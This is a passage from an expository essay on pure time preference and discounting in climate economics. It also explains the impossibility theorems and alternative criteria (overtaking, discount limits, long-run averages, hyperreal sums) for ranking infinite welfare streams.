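Stern set δ at 0.1%, to allow for the chance of extinction, and William Nordhaus set it at 1.5%. Much of their dispute was about how to choose such numbers. Stern treated the choice as an ethical one. Nordhaus wanted the discount rate to fit the returns that people receive on their savings, and he accused Stern of taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner".

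One argument for using market returns holds even if δ is zero and later people's welfare counts as much as ours. If capital earns 5% a year, £100 invested today will be worth about £13,150 in a century. A climate project that costs £100 and yields £500 at that date would pass a test based on Stern's overall rate of 1.4%, but later people would be better off with the investment. This is a good reason to compare public projects with other uses of the money, provided that someone makes the investment and keeps it for later people, and that money can make up for the climate damage.

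To get a positive δ from market behaviour, we have to assume that savers reveal how much they care about later welfare. We can't infer that from returns alone. If capital earns 5% and consumption grows by 2%, the Ramsey rule holds with δ = 1% and η = 2, but also with δ = 0 and η = 2.5.

People who save for retirement are mostly moving consumption from one part of their own lives to another, and people who don't yet exist can't take part in the market. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) argues that if a good life consists in getting what you prefer, your preference for enjoying something sooner deserves some weight, even if you can't justify it. This argument for discounting doesn't apply between generations, because the people who would wait are not the people who have the preference.

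People's patience with their own money may also be weak evidence of how they want governments to treat later generations. Lloyd cites two surveys on this. In one, the more heavily people discounted their own future, the less they discounted the future in questions of public policy. The other found no correlation between private impatience and support for four policies with long-term aims.

Nordhaus's side can still argue that a democratic government should follow its citizens' values, even if philosophers disagree. But the values citizens express depend on the question they are asked. Lloyd discusses a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick in which 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years would be as bad as one next year. When Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save 100 years from now to be as good as one that saved 100 lives this year, the median answer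 was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year.

Lloyd thinks the two results are compatible, because people can regard two deaths as equally bad and still believe they have a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. Frederick suspected that the second question might have led respondents to think they ought to discount, and that some of them might have doubted whether the later lives would really be saved.

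Even a clear majority would establish only what a government has the authority to do. Voters can legitimately choose a policy that gives too little weight to people who cannot vote, who always include later generations.

### What economists and philosophers recommend

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (*Discounting disentangled*, 2018) surveyed people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000. They identified 627 potential experts, of whom 185 gave numerical answers. They asked respondents to imagine advising an international governmental organisation on public projects with effects across generations, and to recommend a global, long-term value for the "rate of societal pure time preference (or utility discount rate)".

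The 180 answers to this question had a median of 0.5% and a mean of 1.1%. The most common answer was zero, and 38% of the experts chose a value between zero and 0.1%. A few gave rates as high as 8%. Drupp and colleagues concluded that economists did not share the "broad consensus" for a rate near zero that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, had described in 2014. Some positive answers may include an allowance for extinction, as Stern's did, because the question did not rule that out.

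The experts also disagreed about method. Drupp and colleagues asked them how much weight a government should give to justice towards later generations and how much to forecasts of market returns. About 80% gave some weight to both, and the median weight on justice was 70%. Their median overall discount rate, which applies to consumption, was 2%.

Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers who had worked on discounting. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, 29 took part. As a group, they too strongly supported an overall discount rate of 2%.

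We can infer little about pure time preference from that agreement, because someone who sets δ at zero can reach 2% through the wealth effect alone, for instance with η = 1 and growth of 2%. An earlier version of the study, *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate and Climate* (2022), did find the two groups' recommendations on the components of the rate "surprisingly similar". But the philosophers were more inclined to question whether adding up discounted welfare was the right approach. With so few replies, the result is weak evidence about philosophers in general, whom Toby Ord describes as nearly unanimous against pure time preference.

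### What a defender of discounting can still claim

The argument against longtermism in the previous section assumes that the weight given to welfare shrinks by the same percentage every year. None of the moral arguments for discounting supports that assumption. Someone who accepts discounting for kinship can count her great-grandchildren's welfare for less than her children's, but she must still give the most remote generation at least as much weight as a living stranger. Limits on sacrifice affect what we must do, and respect for voters affects what a government may do, but neither changes how much later welfare matters.

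An impartial evaluator therefore has good reason to set δ at zero, and a partial one has reason to let it fall towards zero. The main remaining argument for a constant positive rate is mathematical, because without one we may be unable to rank endless streams at all.

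## What no ranking of endless streams can satisfy

The mathematical argument for discounting works by elimination. We need some way to rank endless streams, and a sensible ranking should meet a few basic conditions. The discounted sum meets all of them except equal treatment of periods. Since 1960, economists have proved a series of theorems about how far a ranking can treat periods equally while meeting the other conditions, and most of the results are discouraging. Supporters of the argument conclude that we should give up equal treatment and discount.

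The theorems use different conditions, and the argument is only as good as the conditions it relies on.

### The conditions

- Strong Pareto: a stream that is at least as good in every period and better in some period is better overall. So (2, 1, 1, 1, ...) is better than (1, 1, 1, 1, ...), although they differ in only one period.
- Weak Pareto: a stream that is better in every period is better overall. So (2, 2, 2, ...) is better than (1, 1, 1, ...), but (2, 1, 1, ...) need not be.
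- Finite anonymity: swapping the values of finitely many periods leaves a stream equally good. So (5, 0, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 0, 5, 0, ...) are equally good.
- Unrestricted anonymity: any rearrangement leaves a stream equally good, even one that moves infinitely many values. So (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) are equally good.
- Stationarity: if two streams start with the same value, removing the first period from both does not change their order. If (3, 1, 1, 1, ...) is better than (3, 2, 0, 0, ...), then (1, 1, 1, ...) is better than (2, 0, 0, ...).
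- Continuity: if a series of streams approaches a limit, and every stream in the series is at least as good as some stream y, then the limit is at least as good as y too. The streams (0.1, 0.1, ...), (0.01, 0.01, ...) and so on approach (0, 0, 0, ...), so if they were all at least as good as (1, 0, 0, ...), then (0, 0, 0, ...) would have to be as well.
- Completeness: of any two streams, one is better or they are equally good. A complete ranking can't leave (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) uncompared.

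For continuity, we say that streams approach a limit if the largest gap between stream and limit in any single period shrinks to zero. We also assume that rankings are transitive, so if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c.

A ranking is numerical if some function gives every stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams and equal numbers for equally good ones. Economists call such a function a social welfare function. Every numerical ranking is complete, because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger.

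If each period's value lies between fixed limits, the discounted sum gives every stream a number and satisfies strong Pareto, stationarity and continuity. It violates finite anonymity because swapping the first two values can change a stream's worth. At γ = 0.95, (1, 0, 0, ...) is worth 1 and (0, 1, 0, 0, ...) is worth 0.95. For futures that all end at the same known date, the undiscounted sum meets every condition, so the conflict arises only when there is no last period.

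### Why anonymity has to be finite

Changing the second value of the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) from 0 to 1 gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which is better by strong Pareto.

But it is also a rearrangement of the original stream. The original's first three 1s go in periods 1 to 3 and its first 0 in period 4, followed by the next 1, the next 0, and so on. This uses every value exactly once, because the original has infinitely many 1s and 0s. Unrestricted anonymity implies that the two streams are equally good. So no ranking can satisfy both conditions, even one that is incomplete and doesn't assign numbers to streams.

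Most economists have responded by weakening anonymity. Unrestricted anonymity also has the odd result that a future with 999 good periods for every bad one is exactly as good as a future with 999 bad periods for every good one. Finite anonymity avoids the clash because rearranging values within the first N periods can't change how many 1s those periods contain, and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) always has one more. The weaker condition still rules out pure time preference, which Sidgwick and Ramsey objected to.

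### Koopmans and Diamond

Tjalling Koopmans proved the first of the theorems in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960). He assumed that a ranking is numerical, continuous and stationary, that it responds to changes in the first period, and that its comparison of two first-period values does not depend on what comes later. He assumed nothing about anonymity. He showed that any such ranking must be impatient over at least part of its range, meaning that it ranks a stream higher when the better of two periods comes first. If the trade-off between any two periods is also independent of all the others, the ranking must be a discounted sum with a constant discount factor γ below 1.

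Impatience can follow from conditions that don't mention it. For example, let x be (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and let y be (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which is x delayed by one period. Suppose a complete ranking satisfies strong Pareto and stationarity and puts y at least as high as x.

1. By stationarity, we can put a 1 in front of both streams without changing their order. So 1 followed by y is at least as good as 1 followed by x.
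2. But 1 followed by y is just x. So x is at least as good as 1 followed by x.
3. By strong Pareto, 1 followed by x is better than 0 followed by x, which is just y.
4. So x is better than y, which contradicts what we supposed.

The ranking must therefore put x above y. Someone who counted every 1 equally could also prefer x, because its running total is never behind y's, so this preference does not yet amount to discounting.

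Continuity forces γ, the ratio of each period's weight to the previous period's, below 1. When the trade-offs between periods are independent, each period has its own weight, and stationarity makes γ the same for every pair of neighbouring periods. Suppose γ is 1 or more. A gain of 0.001 in each of 2,000 periods then adds at least 2 to the total, so (0.001, 0.001, ...) is better than (1, 0, 0, ...). The same holds for any smaller positive number, since we can always include more periods. As that number shrinks towards zero, continuity implies that (0, 0, 0, ...) is at least as good as (1, 0, 0, ...), but strong Pareto implies that (1, 0, 0, ...) is strictly better.

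Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that if each period can have any value from 0 to 1, no complete ranking satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity together. This result does not require stationarity or independent trade-offs.

To see why, take a stream that starts with 1 and continues with longer and longer blocks of values: (0, ½), then (0, ⅓, ⅔), then (0, ¼, ½, ¾), and so on. We can move the 0 from the block of four to the first period of the stream, shift the block's other values one period earlier, and put the 1 from the first period at the end of the block, which becomes (¼, ½, ¾, 1). We have only rearranged five values, so the new stream is equally good. The first period has lost 1, and each of the block's four periods has gained ¼.

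With the block of 1,000 values, the first period again loses 1, and 1,000 periods gain 0.001 each. As we use longer blocks, the new streams approach the original stream with its first value cut from 1 to 0. By continuity, that limit is at least as good as the original, but by strong Pareto it is worse.

Both proofs therefore depend on a particular view of when two streams are close. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2021) quotes the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson's remark that continuity in this setting "also reflects a value judgment". In Diamond's case, the gains always add up to 1, whether they are spread over 4 periods or 4 million. But continuity is defined using only the largest gap in any one period, so these gains count as vanishing. Someone who adds up welfare impartially has no reason to accept that, and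 so can reasonably reject continuity.

### Two utility levels are enough

That reply does not work against Basu and Mitra's theorem, which does not assume continuity. In *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* (2003), they proved that no numerical function satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, even if each period has only two possible values, such as 0 and 1.

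The proof constructs more streams than the number line has room for.

1. List the fractions between 0 and 1 by size of denominator: ½, ⅓, ⅔, ¼, ¾, ⅕, ⅖ and so on. Assign the first fraction to the first period, the second to the second period, and continue for ever.
2. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with value 1 in every period whose fraction is below r, and 0 in every other period. For example, x(0.3) begins (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...).
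3. Let z(r) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to 1, so z(0.3) begins (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). By strong Pareto, z(r) is better than x(r) and must have a higher number. This leaves a gap on the number line between the two.
4. Now take any s greater than r. The stream x(s) has a 1 wherever x(r) has one, and infinitely many more, because infinitely many fractions lie between r and s. The stream z(r) has only one more 1 than x(r). If that extra 1 is in a period where x(s) has a 0, swap it into a period where x(s) has a 1 and z(r) has a 0. Finite anonymity allows the swap, and x(s) is still better by strong Pareto.
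5. The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r. Every real number between 0 and 1 has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap.
6. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so we could match every real number with a different fraction. But we can put all the fractions in a list, and Georg Cantor proved that no list contains all the real numbers.

We can check step 4 with s = 0.45. The stream x(0.45) begins (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, ...). Swapping the first two values of z(0.3) gives (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which is no better than x(0.45) in any period and worse in the seventh.

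No cleverer formula can get round this result. If we insist on strong Pareto and finite anonymity, the order of the streams has too many separate steps to fit on the real line. (Some philosophers and economists have turned to larger number systems for this reason.)

### Rankings that nobody can write down

A ranking can be useful without being numerical. For example, one rule compares two streams by their first period, then by their second if the first is a tie, and so on. If periods can have any value between 0 and 1, no real-valued function represents this ranking, but the rule is complete, satisfies strong Pareto and takes one sentence to state. Its fault is that it gives earlier periods absolute priority.

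Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete rankings satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. He began with an incomplete ranking called the Suppes–Sen grading principle. It puts one stream above another if we can rearrange finitely many values of the first so that it is at least as good in every period and better in some. For example, (0, 3, 1, 1, ...) is better than (2, 0, 1, 1, ...), because swapping its first two values gives (3, 0, 1, 1, ...). Any ranking that satisfies both conditions must agree with these comparisons. In *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024) survey several such "core" rankings, each compatible with every ranking that has certain desirable properties.

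The grading principle can't compare (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) with (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) because, however we rearrange finitely many values, each stream is still better than the other in infinitely many later periods. Svensson filled such gaps using Edward Szpilrajn's theorem that we can extend any consistent incomplete ranking to a complete one without reversing any of its comparisons.

Szpilrajn's theorem depends on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that lets mathematicians assume infinitely many choices at once without giving a rule for making them. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that the axiom was unavoidable and that nobody could describe such a ranking explicitly. William Zame and Luc Lauwers each confirmed this by different methods.

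Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, used probability. In the version with two utility levels, a fair coin toss sets each period's value to 1 or 0. If we make two streams this way, each is equally likely, by symmetry, to rank above the other. Reordering finitely many values in either stream makes no difference to the comparison, so by a standard theorem each of these two probabilities is 0 or 1. They can't both be 1, so both are 0, and the streams are almost certain to tie.

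It follows that some fixed stream ties with almost every random stream. If we turn over the first coin of a random stream, the result is just as random, so it almost certainly ties with the fixed stream too. The two versions must then be equally good, but strong Pareto makes one of them better. This contradiction means that the probability we asked about cannot exist, and the ranking is non-measurable.

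This result has two consequences. First, Zame showed that we can neither prove nor disprove the existence of a ranking like Svensson's from the usual axioms of set theory if we replace the full axiom of choice with a weaker principle that is enough for almost all of economics and classical analysis. Second, even with the full axiom, nobody can define a particular ranking and then prove that it is complete and satisfies both conditions. When periods can have any value from 0 to 1, both consequences hold even with weak Pareto in place of strong Pareto.

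Zame also claimed that these rankings must leave almost all (in a technical sense) pairs of streams tied. Greinecker and Nielsen gave a counterexample in which almost no pairs tie, in a correction also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* They also checked that the mistake does not affect Zame's other theorems. A ranking of this kind can therefore leave very few ties, although nobody can describe it explicitly.

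Lauwers's 2010 proof uses lists of dates. A simple version starts with an endless list and builds two streams from it. Stream a has value 1 from the first date to the second, from the third to the fourth, and so on. Stream b has value 1 from the second date to the third, from the fourth to the fifth, and so on. All other values are 0.

If we now cross out the first date and rebuild the streams, the new a is the old b, and the new b is the old a without its first run of 1s. If b was better than a, a is now better than b. If a was at least as good as b, we can make b better than a by crossing out the first date and enough pairs of later ones. So we can reverse the result for any starting list by removing dates. The collection of all lists for which b is better is a non-Ramsey set, and proving that any such set exists requires the axiom of choice.

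### What a user of the ranking would be missing

Suppose a planner has to choose between (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Svensson's theorem shows that there are complete rankings satisfying strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Some of them rank the first stream higher and others the second, and the two axioms give no reason to prefer either stream. Nobody has specified a particular ranking of this kind, so the planner can't use one to decide.

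Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, conclude that policy makers cannot use such a ranking. They are right about the complete ranking, but the planner can still use the grading principle and add rules for the cases she cares about. For instance, stationarity would decide this case in favour of the first stream. But she can't fix in advance a rule that covers every pair of streams and provably satisfies both conditions.

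Being unable to write down a complete ranking may matter little to someone comparing two plans once, but it matters more to anyone who wants to use a fixed procedure for all future comparisons. Zame notes that the same conditions describe a perfectly patient player in an endlessly repeated game, who doesn't care about the order of any finite number of payoffs. We can't write down complete preferences for that player either.

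### Counting the worst periods

Economists have also tried weakening the Pareto condition while keeping finite anonymity and real-number scores. Each row below shows how many periods must improve, with none getting worse, before the stream has to count as better.

| Periods that improve | When a numerical function with finite anonymity exists |
|---|---|
| At least one (strong Pareto) | Never, if there are two or more utility levels |
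| Infinitely many | Never, if there are two or more utility levels |
| A lasting share, such as every tenth period | Only if the number of utility levels is finite |
| All but finitely many ("almost weak Pareto") | Only if no set of utility levels is ordered like the integers |
| Every period (weak Pareto) | Only if no set of utility levels is ordered like the integers |

Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009), in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, proved the result in the second row. The result shows that strong Pareto's sensitivity to single periods in an endless future is not the only source of the problem.

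Weak Pareto is much easier to satisfy. If utility levels are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can give each stream the value of its worst period. Raising utility in every period raises that value, and swapping periods doesn't change it. But this function gives (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 3, 3, 3, ...) the same value, although the second is better in every period except the first.

Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, dated 6 October, remove this defect by counting. With the same utility levels, their function works as follows:

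1. Count the periods at level 1 in each stream. The stream with fewer is better.
2. If the counts are equal and finite, compare the number of periods at level 2, then level 3, and so on.
3. If both streams have infinitely many periods at some level, stop there and call them equally good.

The streams (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 3, 3, 3, ...) each have one period at level 1. The first has infinitely many at level 2 and the second has none, so the second is better.

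To turn this order into numbers, Dubey and Laguzzi list a set of benchmarks chosen so that whenever one stream is better than another, some benchmark separates them. A stream scores ½ if it is at least as good as the first benchmark, another ¼ if it is at least as good as the second, another ⅛ for the third, and so on. The total lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for better streams. This scoring function satisfies stationarity. It even satisfies unrestricted anonymity, because no rearrangement changes how often a level occurs.

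This ranking is a severe guide to choice. It puts (1, 2, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 1, 9, 9, 9, ...) because the second stream has one more period at the lowest level, even though everyone from the third period on is much better off in that stream. It also treats (2, 9, 2, 9, ...) and (2, 2, 2, 2, ...) as equally good, although infinitely many periods are far better in the first. Almost weak Pareto allows this because infinitely many other periods are the same in both streams.

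Whether any such function exists depends on the possible utility levels. Dubey and Laguzzi prove that a numerical function can satisfy finite anonymity and almost weak Pareto if and only if the set of levels contains no subset ordered like the integers, which continue without end in both directions. This means that every non-empty subset must have a lowest or a highest member. Any finite set meets this condition. So do the whole numbers from 1 upwards, because every non-empty subset has a lowest member, and the negative whole numbers, because every non-empty subset has a highest member.

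An interval such as 0 to 1 fails, because it contains the levels

..., ⅙, ¼, ½, ¾, ⅚, ...

which continue towards 0 on one side and towards 1 on the other without reaching either. Take a stream in which each of these levels occurs exactly once, such as (½, ¾, ¼, ⅚, ⅙, ...), and raise every value to the next level up. The new stream begins (¾, ⅚, ½, ⅞, ¼, ...). It is better in every period, but each level still occurs exactly once. Any function that only counts how often each level occurs must give both streams the same number.

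A function that satisfied only finite anonymity could tell these two streams apart, but Ram Sewak Dubey and Tapan Mitra proved in 2011 that no numerical function on such a set satisfies both finite anonymity and even weak Pareto. In a separate paper that year, Dubey extended Lauwers's result to the same sets, so complete rankings that satisfy these two conditions have no explicit description there either. Dubey and Laguzzi conclude that, for almost weak Pareto, either an explicit numerical function exists or no complete ranking that satisfies the conditions can be explicitly described.

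Economists usually treat utility as a continuous quantity, and on that assumption the function does not exist. It does exist if welfare has upper and lower limits and changes only in steps of some minimum noticeable size, because the number of welfare levels is then finite.

### Does discounting follow?

A defender of discounting keeps strong Pareto and real numbers and gives up finite anonymity. Basu and Mitra's theorem shows that her unequal treatment of years can never end. Suppose she discounts for the first 1,000 years and wants to treat all later years equally. If we hold the first 1,000 years fixed, the later years still form an endless stream, so the theorem rules out treating them all equally.

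A ranking can weight periods unequally without using a constant discount factor γ. Hutter's fixed weights of 1/k² also give a numerical ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and continuity, as long as values stay within fixed limits. Getting from unequal weights to a constant γ requires stationarity and Koopmans's assumption that trade-offs between periods are independent.

The theorems also don't determine how large the discount rate should be. A rate of one part in a trillion a year satisfies every condition that a rate of 1% does, and it leaves welfare a billion years from now with 99.9% of its weight. A longtermist could accept that rate without changing any view that matters to her. We would need a different argument to justify discounting the next few centuries heavily.

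One can also reason from the theorems in the other direction. They show that no ranking of endless streams can satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity and also be represented by real numbers, but they don't show which of these three requirements is mistaken. Someone who is more confident that a person's date of birth doesn't matter than that every future's value is a real number can conclude that real numbers are the wrong scale.

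She then has to accept a different loss, because nobody can write down a complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. If she weakens Pareto, she can use an explicit numerical function for some sets of utility levels, but that function ignores improvements that almost everyone would want to count. If she gives up completeness, she can keep both strong Pareto and finite anonymity and still state her rule, but it will leave some pairs of streams unranked. The grading principle leaves a great many unranked. The overtaking criterion, which compares running totals, ranks more pairs, but Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) proved in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that no real-valued function can represent it.

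## Ranking streams by running totals, limits and infinite numbers

An evaluator who refuses to discount can still rank a great many endless streams. She can compare their running totals date by date, or discount a little and then let the discounting vanish. She can also compare long-run averages, or add up each stream in a number system that has room for infinite totals. These methods agree on easy cases and come apart on harder ones, so it helps to put the same four pairs of streams through each of them:

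- (2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...), where the first is better in every period.
- (1, 1, 1, ...) and (0, 1, 1, ...), which differ only in the first period.
- (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which take turns at being better.
- Two streams that take longer and longer turns. The first has value 1 in period 1, 0 in periods 2 to 10, 1 in periods 11 to 100, 0 in periods 101 to 1,000, and so on. The second has 0 wherever the first has 1, and 1 wherever the first has 0.

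### Overtaking and catching up

In the 1960s, Hiroshi Atsumi, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and David Gale developed a way to rank streams by their running totals, and economists use it in growth theory. Under the overtaking criterion, one stream is better than another if its running total is larger at every time after some date. So (2, 2, 2, ...) is better than (1, 1, 1, ...). Likewise, (1, 1, 1, ...) is better than (0, 1, 1, ...), because its running total is larger by 1 at every date.

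The criterion can also rank two streams when each is better than the other in infinitely many periods. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) imagines an immortal person whose daily well-being is either (3, 2, 3, 2, ...) or (4, 0, 4, 0, ...). The running totals are (3, 5, 8, 10, 13, ...) for the first life and (4, 4, 8, 8, 12, ...) for the second. The second life leads on day 1 and the two are level on day 3, but the first leads on every later day, so the criterion ranks it higher.

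*Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* sets out four conditions that commit an evaluator to all of these verdicts. Two are strong Pareto and finite anonymity. The third is a weak form of the rule that adding the same amounts to both streams leaves their order unchanged. Under the fourth, if one stream would be better than the other whenever both stopped at the same date, then it is also better when neither stops.

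That last condition is open to doubt. The streams (½, ¼, ⅛, ...) and (0, ½, ¼, ⅛, ...), which is the first delayed by one period, both add up to exactly 1. But the first has a larger running total at every date, so it overtakes the second.

Overtaking also fails to rank the turn-taking pair. The running totals of (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on, and those of (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and so on. The first stream leads at every odd date, but the two are level at every even date, and overtaking requires a lead at every date from some point on.

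The catching-up criterion requires less. Under it, one stream is at least as good as another if, after some date, its running total is never smaller. By this criterion, the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) is better than (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), because its running total is larger in every other period and equal in the rest.

Economists do not use these names consistently. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) calls the rule just described as catching up "overtaking" and reserves "catching up" for Gale's version, which also allows a stream to be behind by amounts that shrink to zero. Gale's version ranks (½, ¼, ⅛, ...) and its delayed copy as equally good, which is consistent with their equal sums.

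None of these rules can rank the two streams that take longer and longer turns. The first stream's running total is ahead by 1 at date 1, behind by 8 at date 10, ahead by 82 at date 100 and behind by 818 at date 1,000.

### Letting the discounting vanish

Jonsson and Voorneveld's own proposal uses discounting as a temporary tool. To compare streams u and v, they take the difference in each period, discount the differences and add them up:

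D(γ) = (u₁ − v₁) + γ(u₂ − v₂) + γ²(u₃ − v₃) + ...

They then let γ approach 1. If D(γ) approaches a positive number, u is better, and if it approaches zero, the two are equally good. If D(γ) does not converge, u is still at least as good provided that any negative values shrink to zero as γ approaches 1. Every γ below 1 gives more weight to earlier periods, but this bias disappears in the limit, and the ranking satisfies finite anonymity.

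For the turn-taking pair, D(γ) is 1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + .... Adding γD(γ) to this series cancels every term except the first, so D(γ) + γD(γ) = 1 and D(γ) = 1/(1+γ). This is about 0.513 at γ = 0.95 and 0.503 at γ = 0.99. It approaches ½ as γ approaches 1, so the first stream is better by half a unit.

The half is the first stream's average lead, because its lead in running totals alternates between 1 and 0. Georg Frobenius proved in 1880 that whenever the lead has a long-run average, D(γ) approaches that average. Unlike catching up, which depends on whether the lead ever turns negative, the discount limit depends on the lead's average size.

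The discount limit can rank more pairs than running totals can. Suppose we put a value c between 0 and 1 in front of (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and compare the result with the original. The original's lead in running total alternates between 1 − c and −c, so it is ahead at one date and behind at the next, and running totals cannot rank the two streams. The discount limit of the lead is ½ − c, so the two are equally good when c is ½.

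Jonsson and Voorneveld generalize this to the principle that postponing a stream by one period does no harm if we fill the gap with the stream's average. To see why it must be the average, take a stream (a, b, a, b, ...) and suppose that c makes up for one period's delay. By stationarity, two copies of c make up for two periods' delay. But (c, c, a, b, a, b, ...) differs from (a, b, a, b, ...) only in its first two periods, so 2c must equal a + b.

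They prove that if the differences between two streams have a finite sum or eventually repeat, any ranking that satisfies this principle, strong Pareto and the rule about adding the same stream to both sides must match the discount limit.

The discount limit never reverses a ranking made by catching up, but it can turn a strict ranking into a tie. Suppose a stream has value 1 in periods 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 elsewhere. Its running total is 1 higher than that of a copy delayed by one period at those dates, and equal at all others, so catching up ranks the original higher. But those dates become so rare that the long-run average lead is zero, so the two streams are equally good in the discount limit.

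When the turns keep getting longer, D(γ) is about 15 at γ = 0.97, −145 at γ = 0.997 and 1,450 at γ = 0.9997. It keeps changing sign as γ approaches 1, so the pair stays unranked. Even small swings can prevent a ranking. Jonsson and Voorneveld construct a stream whose running total is always 0 or 1 and whose discounted value keeps moving between ¾ and 1 as γ approaches 1, so the method cannot rank it against a single benefit of 0.9 in the first period.

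Such streams may be rare in practice. *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* reports a later result by Jonsson about Markov decision processes, which are models where the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the present choice. According to the post, the discount limit can compare any two streams that these processes generate when there are finitely many options at each step. This result requires a restriction on how the agent chooses, because an agent that counted periods could produce such a stream by switching between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0 for longer and longer turns. If there are finitely many states and each choice depends only on the present state, the streams of expected values are regular enough to compare.

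### Long-run averages

The long-run average of a stream is the limit, as N grows, of its running total after N periods divided by N. It is 2 for (2, 2, 2, ...) and 1 for (1, 1, 1, ...). It is ½ for both turn-taking streams, so they are equally good by this measure. It is also 1 for (0, 1, 1, ...), because the missing unit lowers the average by only 1/N, which shrinks to zero.

Averaging is related to the discount limit because a stream's average, when it exists, can also be found by multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ and letting γ approach 1. For (1, 1, 1, ...) against (0, 1, 1, ...), the difference between the discounted sums is 1 at every γ. Jonsson and Voorneveld use the limit of this difference, which is 1, while averaging first multiplies the difference by 1 − γ, so the limit is 0.

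Averaging assigns a real number to every stream that has an average. Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, shows that on these streams the criterion satisfies completeness, continuity and finite anonymity. It avoids the conflict in Diamond's theorem by weakening Pareto, so that a stream must rank above another if it is better in every period by at least some fixed amount.

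He then proves that averaging is the only ranking of these streams that meets two further conditions. The first is that adding the same amount to both streams in a single period does not change their order. The second lets us compare endless streams by looking at longer and longer opening stretches, each continued forever at its own average level.

The first of these conditions, together with finite anonymity, makes it irrelevant who receives a given benefit. Suppose two streams begin (5, 1) and (3, 3) and are identical from then on. If we add 2 to the second period of each, they begin (5, 3) and (3, 5). These new streams are equally good by finite anonymity, because swapping the first two values turns one into the other. The original streams were therefore equally good too.

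Satisfying only the weaker Pareto condition is a serious drawback in an ethical evaluator. A thousand years of misery at the start of an endless future make no difference to its long-run average. An improvement for everybody also makes no difference if it shrinks towards zero over time. For example, the stream (½, ⅓, ¼, ...) is better than (0, 0, 0, ...) in every period and its running total grows without limit, but both streams have a long-run average of zero.

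Some streams have no average either. With the longer and longer turns, the first stream's running average keeps swinging between about 0.09 and 0.91. Nakamura extends his result to all streams whose values stay within fixed limits. His conditions then allow many rankings, all of which agree with the average where it exists and never contradict catching up. The conditions require this stream's value to lie between about 0.09 and 0.91 but don't determine it exactly. An evaluator could value each stream at the lowest level to which its running average keeps returning. Both streams in the pair then get the same value, about 0.09, and she has a complete ranking that she can write down, provided she accepts the weaker Pareto condition.

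Comparing running totals only at every second date makes the turn-taking streams equally good, since their totals are always level then, and still lets single periods matter. But this method violates stationarity. If we put a 1 in front of both streams, they become (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), and the first now leads by 1 at every second date, so adding the same first value to both has broken the tie. As the previous section showed, strong Pareto and stationarity together rule out a tie between the turn-taking streams.

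### Adding up with hyperreal numbers

Ordinary sums cannot distinguish one infinite total from another, and averages lose every finite difference. Ord proposes to keep both kinds of difference by adding up streams in the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinite and infinitely small ones. Pivato (2008), in *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions*, had already used them to rank all endless streams without discounting, including streams that grow exponentially. Ord had independently suggested the idea to Bostrom in 2004, and Bostrom included it among three possible replacements for the usual way of totalling value in an infinite world.

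The method works as follows:

1. List the stream's running totals. For (1, 1, 1, ...), the list is 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Treat the whole list as a single number. An ordinary number such as 5 becomes the list 5, 5, 5 and so on.
3. Add, subtract, multiply and divide lists position by position.
4. Treat two lists as the same number if they match at a "large" set of positions. One list is greater than another if its entries are greater at a large set of positions.

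The list 1, 2, 3, ... is an infinite number, written ω. It exceeds every ordinary number, because its entries eventually pass any ordinary number and stay above it. The running totals of the stream (1, 1, 1, ...) are 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the stream is worth ω. The running totals of (2, 2, 2, ...) are 2, 4, 6 and so on, so it is worth 2ω. Those of (0, 1, 1, ...) are 0, 1, 2 and so on, each 1 less than the matching entry of ω, so it is worth ω − 1.

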